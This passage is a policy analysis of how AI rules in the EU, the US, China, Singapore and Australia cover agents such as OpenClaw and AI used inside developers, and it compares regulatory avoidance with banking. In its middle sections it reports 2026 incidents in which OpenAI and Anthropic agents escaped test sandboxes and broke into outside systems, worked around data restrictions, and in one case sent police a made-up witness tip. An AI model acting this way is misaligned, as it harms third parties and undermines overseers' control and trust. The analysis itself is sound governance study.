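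The Dutch government gave parliament a fuller account on 29 April. Aerdts (2026), the state secretary responsible, described the AI Act much as the Commission does, and added that the EU's Digital Services Act may require very large online platforms to deal with risks from agents on their services. Aerdts also acknowledged that responsibility for what an assistant does can become unclear, and urged people to be very cautious with OpenClaw for now.

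Singapore relied on voluntary advice. In a case study of 14 May, IMDA advises users to run OpenClaw on a separate device, withhold administrator rights, give each agent a narrow job and require human approval for payments and deletions. IMDA accepts that an assistant with less access is less useful, and asks users to take on the risk deliberately, not by overlooking a default setting. In its *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw*, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore advises organisations to check for themselves whether newer variants are secure enough.

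China addressed more of the chain. *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026) reports that a centre under the Ministry of Public Security warned on 13 March that many installations were directly exposed to the internet. On 22 March, the national computer emergency centre and an industry association issued guidance. CGTN (2026) reports that it advised users to isolate the software, much as Singapore did, and asked cloud companies to assess and strengthen the machines they rent out. A cloud company can secure thousands of installations at once, but the AI Act has no separate role for one that only hosts an agent.

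The Chinese government also warned state enterprises and agencies not to install OpenClaw on office computers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*. On 8 May three agencies issued guidelines on AI agents in general. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) describes the guidelines as promoting both standardised use and innovation. Huanqiu's commentary *为何要给“会干活的AI”立规矩?* calls them China's first rules specifically for agents and mentions OpenClaw among the reasons for them.

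Much of this advice is for the people who run the software. They can act on it immediately, but many chose OpenClaw because it was easy to set up. Gardhouse and colleagues cite experience in the United States, where software companies passed security work on to users who lacked practical control. OpenClaw users have that control but may lack the skill to do the work, so the result could be much the same.

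### What legal scholars propose

*AI Agents Under EU Law* is more confident than Gardhouse and colleagues that existing law can handle agents. It sorts them into nine types and shows which laws apply to each type's actions. A customer service agent that issues refunds has to meet the AI Act's transparency rules and data protection law. If it also helps decide who gets credit, it becomes high-risk. The provider's basic task is therefore to list everything the agent does, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. But the paper finds that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements.

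This method suits a company that sells a finished agent for a known job. The OpenClaw project could not complete the list, because each user chooses the connections after installing the software. The bookkeeper could list her own agent's connections, but she would have to read the invoice skill's code to know what the skill does with her data.

Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg propose focusing on the layer that coordinates agents. In OpenClaw this layer is the scaffold, which could block some of the model's requests or ask the user first. Rules for this layer would apply where many of the useful controls belong. But someone would still have to carry out the rules, and anyone can copy and alter open-source software.

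### Whether other laws already fill the gap

A defender of the present rules can point out that the AI Act was never meant to work alone. Data protection, product liability, cybersecurity and sector rules also apply to agents. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that a Commission spokesperson said in September 2026 that the EU has "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. The OpenClaw cases support part of this argument.

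Data protection law does the most to assign responsibility for these agents. The Dutch authority stressed that organisations remain responsible for personal data whether their software is commercial or open-source. The bookkeeper must therefore take precautions before anything goes wrong, and she has to answer for it if her agent leaks her clients' records. But the law covers only personal data and exempts purely personal or household activity. It might not have applied to the intelligence material that Olejnik's site received, although confidentiality agreements might have.

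Sector rules add duties for some organisations. The law firm briefing *Moltbook & OpenClaw* (Simmons & Simmons, 2026) says that regulated businesses may have to treat an agent as outsourcing or as a model risk, with the controls and records this involves. It also warns that employees may install OpenClaw without telling their IT department, leaving the employer with duties for an agent it does not know about.

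Product liability law offers less help. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so an injured person can claim compensation for a defect without proving that the maker was careless. It applies only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It covers injury, property damage and the loss of private data, but not damage to reputation, so the volunteer would probably get nothing from it. Defamation law might help if the volunteer could find out who ran the agent, and making that possible is one reason for proposals to give agents identifiers.

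Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels whom Soares interviewed, notes that a manufacturer can also defend itself by arguing that a product left its control against its will. For an AI system, courts would have to decide whether it is enough that the maker did not want the harm, or whether to examine what the maker did to prevent it. The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive but withdrew it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports renewed calls for such a law and discusses the gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament.

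The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for software and connected devices, comes closest to covering the flaws in OpenClaw itself. Under the text adopted in 2024, its main duties begin in December 2027. The Act has lighter rules for foundations that support open-source software meant for commercial use. They must have a security policy and cooperate with authorities, but they do not face fines. OpenClaw's foundation could fall into this group, but an anonymous author of a single free skill probably would not.

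Existing law therefore works best when an organisation runs or sells the agent. It does much less when a private user runs free software with a skill written by a stranger. That gap may narrow as companies sell packaged versions. Fudan University counted more than a dozen large Chinese technology companies with compatible products by March 2026, and Nvidia offers a business version called NemoClaw. A company that sells such a product in Europe is a manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive, even if the defect lies in the free code it started from.

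## Do the rules cover AI used only inside the company that built it?

European and American rules only partly cover AI used inside the company that built it. A developer that runs an agent on its own model for its own staff is model provider, system provider and deployer at once, so responsibility cannot get lost between companies, as it can with OpenClaw. But many duties begin when a company releases a model or puts a system on sale, and the developer may never release this agent. In 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing or using themselves broke into other organisations' computers, and Californian officials concluded that their law did not require a report on the best-known case.

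### Why release can be too late

An AI agent with an internet connection can harm people outside the company that built it before it is released, and it may do useful work for the company while engineers are still developing it. Kwon and Casper (2026) argue in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that AI rules inherited the assumptions that a product cannot harm outsiders until it is sold and that development ends before use begins. The first assumption works for a kettle, because a faulty one cannot burn a customer while it is still in the factory, so product safety law does not need to apply until the maker sells it.

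Internal systems also differ from the products that customers see. Developers train their commercial models to refuse harmful requests and add filters to catch misuse, but their own researchers often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. A customer's chatbot cannot run code on the developer's servers, whereas an internal research agent may read the company's code, start training runs and give work to other AI systems. Customers want a product that stays the same from week to week, but engineers can retrain an internal model every day and make separate variants for different teams. Tests of the released version are therefore a poor guide to the internal one.

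AI systems used inside a company also shape its later products. Kwon and Casper cite a 2025 statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI wrote about 90 per cent of the company's code. Outsiders can examine a new model once it is on sale, but not the internal systems used in building it.

### Four sets of rules

Kwon and Casper compared four frameworks as they stood in January 2026, before Illinois passed its law. The four were the EU AI Act with its Code of Practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in the US Senate. They found three gaps in all four frameworks. It was unclear which internal uses the rules covered, assessments came at fixed points while systems kept changing, and regulators depended on companies for information.

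In Europe, the uncertainty about coverage comes from two articles of the AI Act. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. Article 3(11) counts supplying a system for the developer's "own use" as putting it into service, so a developer whose agent runs the payroll has put it into service. An agent that writes code for the next model is harder to classify, because the company relies on its work, which is also research. Kwon and Casper cite other scholars' warning that companies could avoid the Act by organising their work as research. Even if the exemption does not apply, few duties follow unless the agent has a high-risk use, and AI research is not among the high-risk uses listed in Annex III.

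The Code of Practice goes further by requiring developers that follow it to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But they define their own risk levels and decide which are acceptable, so a developer could classify its internal environment as low-risk and avoid the stricter precautions.

California's and New York's laws explicitly mention internal use. Both define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a developer does not have to issue a transparency report for a model it uses only internally. But large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also review their assessments when deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally".

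Neither law defines "extensively". Suppose 200 engineers try an unreleased model for a week, and then a single agent uses it to write training code for three months. The second use involves fewer people but probably matters more to the company. The laws don't specify whether to measure use by the number of users, hours, computation or how far the company relies on the results. The developer makes the first judgement and has a reason to decide that its use is not yet extensive.

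The Senate bill has a different weakness. It covers developers of advanced AI broadly, but its main sanction is to ban those that do not comply from deployment, which it defines as giving access to someone outside the company. The ban would not affect a developer that never planned a release.

### Assessments that go out of date

Suppose a developer assesses an internal model in January. Throughout February, engineers retrain it on the company's own code and connect it to more tools. By March, it may be able to do things the assessment did not cover, even though no single change was large.

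Under the Californian and New York laws, the developer sets the criteria for when a modified model needs new disclosures. The European Code is more specific, naming extra inference compute and access to new tools as reasons to evaluate a model again, so it covers some changes that a training-compute threshold misses. But the developer needs to reassess only when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that changes have "materially undermined" its earlier safety case. If it judges each change separately, it may never have to reassess.

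The two states also require large developers to send regular confidential summaries of their internal-use risk assessments, which Kwon and Casper describe as quarterly. They point out that officials receive no test results, methods or logs with these summaries and cannot independently check them. SB 53, as published on the legal database CounselStack, exempts the summaries from public records requests, so outside researchers cannot check them either. In Europe, developers must file detailed reports only on models they place on the market. For a purely internal model, the AI Office mainly receives a high-level description of the company's procedures.

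### Jurisdiction and information

A regulator usually establishes jurisdiction over a company before it demands documents. Kwon and Casper argue that this order does not work for internal systems, because the facts that decide whether the law applies, such as the training compute, are in the company's files. The regulator would need those files to establish that it has the power to demand them.

The Senate bill would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model parameters, but officials would first have to know which developers to ask. A company could run a powerful internal system for years without complying, unless an employee reported it.

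This argument applies more strongly to some companies than to others. Officials hardly need confidential files to suspect that OpenAI trains frontier models, but they might never hear of an investment firm that trained one for its own trading and sold no AI. New York's registration duty helps with such companies because it requires developers to come forward. But Kwon and Casper note that a registration identifies the developer, not the systems it runs.

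The companies don't always know what their agents have done either. OpenAI has been spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). A regulator who could read all of the company's existing reports would still have missed any incidents OpenAI had not yet found.

### OpenAI's agents in 2026

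In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the AI platform. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, says they were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model, according to the broadcaster KQED. On 16 July, Hugging Face described the attack, and on 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models were involved.

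SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. On 10 August an official from that office told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold". LawAI, a legal research institute, thinks it is "far from clear" whether the attack would have to be reported under the Californian, New York or Illinois law. California's list of critical incidents consists mostly of deaths, injuries and catastrophes. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

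Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called the law's failure to cover the attack a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed the law but asked legislators on 22 August to strengthen it. Goryachev, a technology commentator, reports that the company wants the law to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation.

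An earlier incident, on 19 June, became public later. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says this happened "during internal training and evaluation". Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent lacked the safeguards public models usually have. OpenAI told the government it had found no evidence that patient records were accessed.

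OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. It used an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff did not see the message until the following afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI's chief strategy officer told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand the facts first, and agreed that the breach might have remained undiscovered if OpenAI had not reported it.

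Australia had no reporting duty specific to AI incidents. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines, and the government accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

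California's law would probably have helped Australia little, even if the breach had counted as a critical incident. The 15-day deadline runs from discovery, so a report would have been due by about 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI's email. But the report would have gone to California. The law lets officials share such reports with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and state agencies, and does not mention foreign governments. Only better monitoring, which OpenAI now wants California to require, could have shortened the 54 days before the breach was discovered; a reporting deadline could not.

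### Anthropic's agents in 2026

After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations, with the earliest cases in April. The models were taking part in simulated hacking exercises run with an outside contractor. Their instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic identified all three incidents by 24 July and began notifying the organisations on 27 July, and the first two it reached had not noticed anything.

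Anthropic first attributed the incidents more to faulty test arrangements than to the models. In a September follow-up, it reported that one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, still attacked when researchers altered the record to make it clearer that the targets were real. The company now called the models' actions misaligned, meaning contrary to its intentions, though narrow in scope. A regulator that had received only a summary in July would have had the milder account. This supports Kwon and Casper's objection to summaries, although Anthropic corrected the account itself and published the transcript.

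Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, covers less serious behaviour on real websites. Claude sometimes submitted forms it should not have and sometimes worked around restrictions on data. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and judged the impact minimal.

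IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) gives one example, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone matching the description in the area, and it left the name and contact fields empty.

| Incident | Where it arose | When those affected learned of it | Duty to report |
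|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Internal testing | By 16 July, before OpenAI's public disclosure | Not met, according to Californian officials |
| OpenAI and Medicare | Internal training and evaluation | 11 September, 84 days after the breach | No Australian duty specific to AI |
| Anthropic and three organisations | Testing with a contractor | From 27 July, up to three months after the breach | Doubtful in California, since Anthropic reported no deaths or injuries |
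| Anthropic's October cases | Testing and internal use | By 9 October for the government agencies | Doubtful in California for the same reason |

None of these incidents came from a customer's use of a product. But some of the models were already on sale, so a duty limited to unreleased models would not have covered every case. The European Code may cover more, because it requires developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches even if they never release the model.

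### Why research might stay outside the rules

Anthropic's account of its July incidents offers a good argument for treating research differently. The safeguards on its public models would have blocked the attacks, but the tests were meant to measure what the models could do without safeguards. A law requiring full safeguards in every experiment would make it harder for developers to discover dangerous abilities before release.

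Kwon and Casper add that broad rules could burden legitimate research and discourage useful experiments. Developers also have trade secrets to protect, and detailed files held by a regulator could leak. Harsh penalties could also discourage companies from searching old records, which is how several of these incidents came to light. Kwon and Casper suggest legal protection for companies that disclose problems in good faith.

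These are strong reasons to leave sealed experiments alone, but weaker reasons to let a company stay silent after its agent has entered somebody else's system. The company can warn the system's owner without revealing how it trained the model, and the owner needs the warning whether or not the work was research. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting.

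An agent that stays inside the company and helps build its successor is harder to regulate, because there is no outside victim to notify. Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on how the company uses such a system, for example whether it relies on the system's work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. Regulators would still depend on the company's description of that use. Duties could instead begin once a system has used a set total amount of inference compute. This would be easier to check, but it could burden a large harmless experiment and miss a small dangerous one.

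## Is AI repeating what happened in banking?

AI agents now do a great deal that tests of models do not cover, much as conduits and mortgage companies did a great deal of lending outside banking supervision. But the causes may differ. Banks set up conduits largely because doing so let them hold less capital. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that AI capabilities mostly outgrew the rules, with little sign that companies moved them to escape oversight. That evidence is thin, though, and Europe's main duties for high-risk systems have not begun, so companies could still start avoiding the rules deliberately.

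Avoidance and proxy drift predict different things.

| What to look at | If companies are avoiding the rules | If the technology has outgrown them |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Models crowd just below a threshold | Capable models lie well below it, at many sizes |
| Product descriptions | They change when a duty approaches, while the product stays the same | They change when the product does |
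| Release dates | Products arrive late, or never, where AI rules are strict | Dates do not depend on AI rules |
| Lightly covered products | They grow faster once duties begin, mainly where the duties apply | They grow before the duties begin, and also where there are none |

### Models just below a threshold

No published study appears to have measured whether AI models cluster just below a compute threshold, and the data for one would be poor. Epoch AI lists models above 10^25 FLOP, but some developers disclose so little that it has to estimate their models' compute indirectly. If an estimate can be wrong by a factor of two, a model that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP could be estimated at anywhere from 4.5 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25. Errors that large would hide a cluster just under the threshold. Companies' reports to regulators would be more precise, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026)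 finds that no regime has an independent technical means of checking them.

A visible cluster of firms near a regulatory limit would not settle the matter either. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026), a theoretical paper, separates what firms do from what regulators measure. When measurements are rough, firms that are near a limit appear scattered on both sides of it. Better measurements show them close to the limit, so a cluster can appear even if no firm has changed its behavior.

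The available evidence on individual developers points towards drift. Anthropic disclosed that many of its 2026 models took far less than 10^26 FLOP, whereas a company trying to stay under the American threshold would have stopped just short of it. Anthropic has also asked lawmakers to lower that threshold, which would be an odd request if it had chosen its models' size to stay below it. xAI has gone well past the threshold. Its Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26 FLOP.

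Developers can avoid a compute threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified for reaching frontier capability with less of the training compute that the law counts: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and spending more compute when the model runs. But these techniques can also save money, so a company might use them even if no threshold existed.

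### Relabelled products and missing documents

There is no good evidence yet that AI companies are relabelling products to escape duties. They would benefit from doing so mainly with high-risk systems, because that classification depends heavily on the provider's stated purpose, and the duties for those systems start in December 2027 at the earliest. The first signs of avoidance might appear in contracts and terms of service. For example, a company might forbid customers to use its assistant for hiring but leave the assistant unchanged. A regulator would still have to find out whether customers obeyed the clause, because a company that has really stopped serving employers has not just relabelled its product.

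Some AI developers appear to have responded to the model rules more simply, by not complying. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports finding 39 of the training-content summaries that the AI Act requires, and estimates that about 20 models still lacked one in early August 2026. The analysis is preliminary and excludes models for which enforcement starts in 2027, but if it is right, about a third of the expected summaries were missing.

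Restructuring to avoid a rule takes effort. A bank had to set up a conduit because its supervisor would have noticed a plain shortage of capital, but an AI company that expects no penalty for a missing document has no need to redesign its product. The absence of elaborate avoidance in AI may therefore mean only that companies can still ignore the rules without serious penalty.

The Commission's powers to enforce the model rules began on 2 August 2026. They include fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. How companies behave from now on will be a better test than how they behaved in 2025.

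### Releases withheld from Europe

The best data come from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) study of 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these releases, 11 per cent reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, compared with 7 per cent for the UK. Meta had the highest rate in the EU, at about 26 per cent.

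The researchers used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each of 68 delays and non-releases. They tentatively attributed 56 to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. The main regulatory cause was data protection law, especially as applied to training on personal data. They found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything.

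This is evidence that AI companies respond to costly rules. The EU and the UK have broadly similar data protection laws, and GovAI's researchers think the EU's higher figure probably reflects tougher enforcement and slower official guidance. It is weaker evidence than the best studies of banks provide, because it depends on judgements about companies' motives. CEPA, a Washington policy institute, reports that many European policymakers suspect companies of delaying products to make a political point, while the companies say they are being prudent. It is hard to tell these motives apart using public sources.

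The data also provide little evidence about the AI Act as it now stands. Its duties for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the period, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a public release in the EU. But they restricted several powerful models to selected organisations, and American export controls led Anthropic to withdraw models. GovAI's researchers suggest that American security concerns may now be a bigger barrier for Europeans than European regulation.

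Later examples are hard to interpret. Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the United States on 8 September 2026, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced its arrival in the EU on 7 December, 90 days later. The delay is consistent with avoiding a newly enforceable law, but Muse was at first available only in the United States, so people in countries with lighter rules also had to wait. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency got access to Mythos 5 after a similar three-month lag. Anthropic had given that model only to selected partners, so the lag is not evidence about ordinary sales.

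Withholding a product also differs from what banks did. When a bank moved a loan into a conduit, the borrower still had the loan, but Europeans who cannot get an AI product don't receive an unsupervised version of it instead. A company that keeps a model to itself may not escape the law either. As Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, the AI Act can cover models that their developers never release.

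### Why agents spread

The timing of agents' spread is weak evidence that people were avoiding Europe's rules. Agents spread after the first duties for models took effect in August 2025, and OpenClaw appeared that November. But Steinberger, its developer, had written a scaffold, so he had no duties as a model provider to escape. Many people in China also adopted OpenClaw, and Europe's law gave them no reason to. It would be most useful to compare the growth of agents in heavily and lightly regulated uses, but nobody has published that comparison. For Europe's high-risk duties, it cannot begin until they apply.

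Drift explains the sequence more simply. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the European Commission, and OpenAI released its first reasoning models the following month. Legislators had written a law about models just before developers found a new way to make systems more capable. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* says the word "model" was reasonable when legislators drafted the Act but became a liability once systems and agents were important sources of risk.

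Developers also had technical reasons to change direction, unrelated to legal thresholds. The same paper, written in early 2025, cites press reports that leading companies had been disappointed with their latest large pretraining runs. Leading models were then using around 15 trillion tokens of text, out of an estimated world supply of 300 trillion, so a few more generations of growth would have exhausted the supply. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* adds that ever-larger runs paused because companies ran out of chips and researchers found more efficient ways to turn computing power into performance.

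As technology changes, a rule can also come to cover too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter in Europe's Code of Practice assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 providers. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they warn that the 10^25 FLOP threshold may have suited the handful of models above it when the AI Act passed, but may soon stop working as intended. Covering too many models would not help a company trying to avoid the rules.

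Both explanations can be true at different times, with drift opening a gap and avoidance later keeping it open. Online mortgage lenders grew because banks faced heavier regulation and because customers liked applying online. Similarly, a company might build agents because customers want them, and later discover that selling them carries fewer duties than selling a new model would.

### Costs, measurement and suppliers

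Banks could work out what they saved by moving a loan. Moving $1 billion of loans saved a bank $4 million a year, at the 40 cents per $100 estimated for conduits. The closest figure for AI is an estimate of €29,300 a year for each system, cited in the Korean news report *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026). This estimate is too rough to compare directly with a bank's costs, but it suggests a different pattern of incentives.

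The capital requirement grew with the amount a bank lent, so the largest lenders had the most to save by avoiding it. If compliance costs roughly the same for every AI system, small sellers have the strongest reason to avoid it. A compliance cost of €29,300 is 0.3 per cent of revenue for a hiring agent that brings in €10 million a year, but almost half for one that brings in €60,000. Avoidance after 2027 may therefore appear first among small companies with sensitive products, which regulators are less likely to be watching than OpenAI or Google.

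Investigators in finance also had a common unit. They could add up conduits' commercial paper in dollars, compare it with each bank's equity and track the market's decline week by week. Economists calculated the share of mortgages outside the rules, but nobody can do the same for agent activity because it has no agreed unit. The retailer's restocking system might count as one agent, 400 calls to a model, two million tokens or €5,000 of purchases. Counting agents would give it the same weight as a system that drafts birthday messages, while counting purchases would miss an agent that deletes files.

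The closest similarity is dependence on a few suppliers. Conduits needed a bank's guarantee before money market funds would buy their commercial paper, so supervisors could have reached every guaranteed conduit through its sponsoring bank. Most AI agents need a model from one of a few developers. The developer receives the agents' requests and can cut off their access, so a regulator can reach many agents through it.

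The suppliers' incentives differ, however. A sponsoring bank had guaranteed its conduit, so it had to pay when the conduit's loans went bad. A model developer earns money when customers run agents but gives no such guarantee, so it usually bears little of the loss when an agent goes wrong, though its reputation may suffer.

Some agents also have no supplier for regulators to go through, because their owners run downloaded models. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, warns that open Chinese models are catching up with the leading ones and seem harder for Western authorities to reach. An agent running on such a model is more like the independent mortgage companies that grew after 2008 than like a conduit.

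Finally, banks have access to public support, which Pessoa lists on the CLS Blue Sky Blog among the features that set them apart from other financial firms. That support gives the government a financial reason to supervise banks. No government insures people against losses caused by AI agents, so developers lack the particular incentive to take risks that guaranteed deposits give banks. But regulators also have no comparable protection to offer companies that accept stricter rules.

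### Which lessons carry over

Paech and Cohen make the fullest case for learning from finance in *Regulatory governance of the digital economy*, a 2026 working paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The paper draws on eighteen case studies from the 2008 crisis and the later growth of digital finance, according to LSE's *Governing the digital economy demands a post-financial crisis scale of commitment* (2026). It identifies six problems that regulators of both industries face, including poor information, slow adaptation and weak international coordination. These comparisons concern regulators' difficulties, so they can hold even if AI companies are not avoiding rules.

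One lesson is to require information before trouble starts. Paech argues in *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment* that authorities cannot act on a risk they cannot see. The lesson also applies well to AI, since Australia learned of a breach of its Medicare portal from the company whose agent had caused it. But information was not enough in finance. American supervisors knew in 2004 that a liquidity guarantee could expose a bank to its conduit's bad loans, yet they still required only a tenth of the usual capital.

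Paech also concludes that authorities handle emergencies better when procedures already exist. They improvised when the investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, but they had procedures in place when Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 and responded in a more orderly way. AI regulators can apply this lesson without settling why agents escaped the rules. A reporting channel set up in advance could have shortened the nine days that OpenAI's warning about Medicare took to reach the prime minister's office.

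The advice to judge an activity by its economic substance only partly applies to AI. Paech wants regulators to treat activities alike if they do the same thing and create the same risks. This works for a conduit because regulators can compare it with a regulated equivalent, a loan on a bank's books. It would also work for a hiring agent sold as a general assistant. But the retailer's purchasing agent has no regulated equivalent. The closest match is a purchasing clerk, who needs no licence, so the comparison gives regulators no existing duty to apply.

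Capital requirements are an even weaker model for AI oversight, because they depend on losses that supervisors can express in money. Nobody can yet say how much an AI developer should set aside for an agent that might defame someone or break into a hospital's computers.

Paech also makes the strongest objection to the comparison. After 2008, financial supervisors could agree on stability as their shared aim, but governments disagree about what digital regulation is for because they weigh privacy, competition, free expression and innovation differently. Technical cooperation cannot remove those disagreements. Paech proposes that governments cooperate where their interests coincide and make access to their markets conditional on following their rules. Europe seems to have some power to set such conditions, since by GovAI's figures the four companies brought 89 per cent of their releases to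 the EU without delay.

If drift is the main problem so far, how quickly governments can revise a rule matters more than how well they can detect evasion. The research described in University of Exeter's *EU's AI “guardrails” cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns* calls the EU's AI Act a "rigidity trap" because its rules took years to negotiate and are hard to adjust. But *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* predicts that routine updates can start a cycle in which companies find a way around each new version. That cycle depends on companies looking for the limits of the rules, and more of them will have a reason to do so from December 2027.

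## Who decides which category a new system falls into?

The company that makes an AI system usually decides first which legal category the system belongs in, and it can usually keep selling or using the system while others dispute that decision. The delay helps the company even if its decision turns out to be wrong. Some financial firms have classified themselves in a similar way, but for others a regulator had to decide first and defend its reasons in court. The American government also acted first in June 2026, when it made Anthropic withdraw two AI models.

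### Banks that dropped half of the definition

A 1956 US law put companies that own banks under Federal Reserve supervision and barred them from owning most other kinds of business. From 1970, the law counted an institution as a bank only if it both accepted demand deposits, which customers can withdraw at any time, and made commercial loans. Institutions that did only one became known as "nonbank banks".

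Di Lucido and colleagues describe how Gulf and Western, a conglomerate that sold car parts, sugar and oil, used the definition in 1980. It bought Fidelity National Bank, which had disposed of its commercial loans and promised to make no more. The OCC allowed the purchase, and in March 1981 the Federal Reserve agreed that Fidelity was not a bank. Others followed. The OCC received 53 such applications before April 1984 and 388 more by late May 1985. The fastest-growing nonbank bank, an affiliate of the retailer Sears, started with $27 million in deposits and passed $1 billion within a year.

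In January 1984 the Federal Reserve tried to close the gap by defining "demand deposit" and "commercial loan" more broadly. It treated a deposit as a demand deposit if the institution in practice paid it on demand, and it counted several substitutes for commercial loans as commercial loans. The Supreme Court rejected both definitions in 1986. The next year Congress redefined "bank" to include every institution with federal deposit insurance, but it exempted existing nonbank banks.

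These firms did not have to hide anything, because a test that requires two things at once is easy to escape by giving up either one. The Federal Reserve then had to persuade a court that the test's wording covered more than it appeared to. It failed, and the firms that had moved early kept their position.

### MetLife and GE Capital

After the 2008 crisis, Congress let regulators make the initial decision about a company's category. It created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which could place a large non-bank company under Federal Reserve supervision if the company's distress might threaten the financial system. The council designated the insurer MetLife for this supervision in December 2014, and MetLife sued.

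On 30 March 2016 federal judge Rosemary Collyer cancelled the designation. The council had promised in its own guidance to assess how vulnerable a company was to distress, but it had assumed that MetLife was in distress and asked only what would follow. It had also refused to consider what supervision would cost the company. The judge found only that the council had not justified its decision, not that MetLife was safe. The government dropped its appeal in January 2018.

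MetLife remained designated during the case, so it gained nothing from delay. But the council had to give reasons that a court could compare with its published method.

GE Capital, the finance arm of General Electric, left the category without a lawsuit. The council designated it in July 2013 and released it in June 2016 because it had sold enough businesses to cut its assets by more than half and relied much less on short-term borrowing. Unlike Fidelity, which had given up one activity to fit a definition, GE Capital gave up much of what had made it dangerous. That was the purpose of the rule, though General Electric also had commercial reasons for selling.

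### OpenAI's two conditions

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. A developer therefore writes its own categories and decides which one its model falls into. The first public dispute over such a decision concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI released on 5 February 2026. Within days the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by leaving out safeguards its framework required, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

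OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. When OpenAI deploys such a model internally on a large scale, the framework requires safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to stop the model itself from working against the company. The line that requires these safeguards sets no conditions beyond High capability and large-scale internal deployment.

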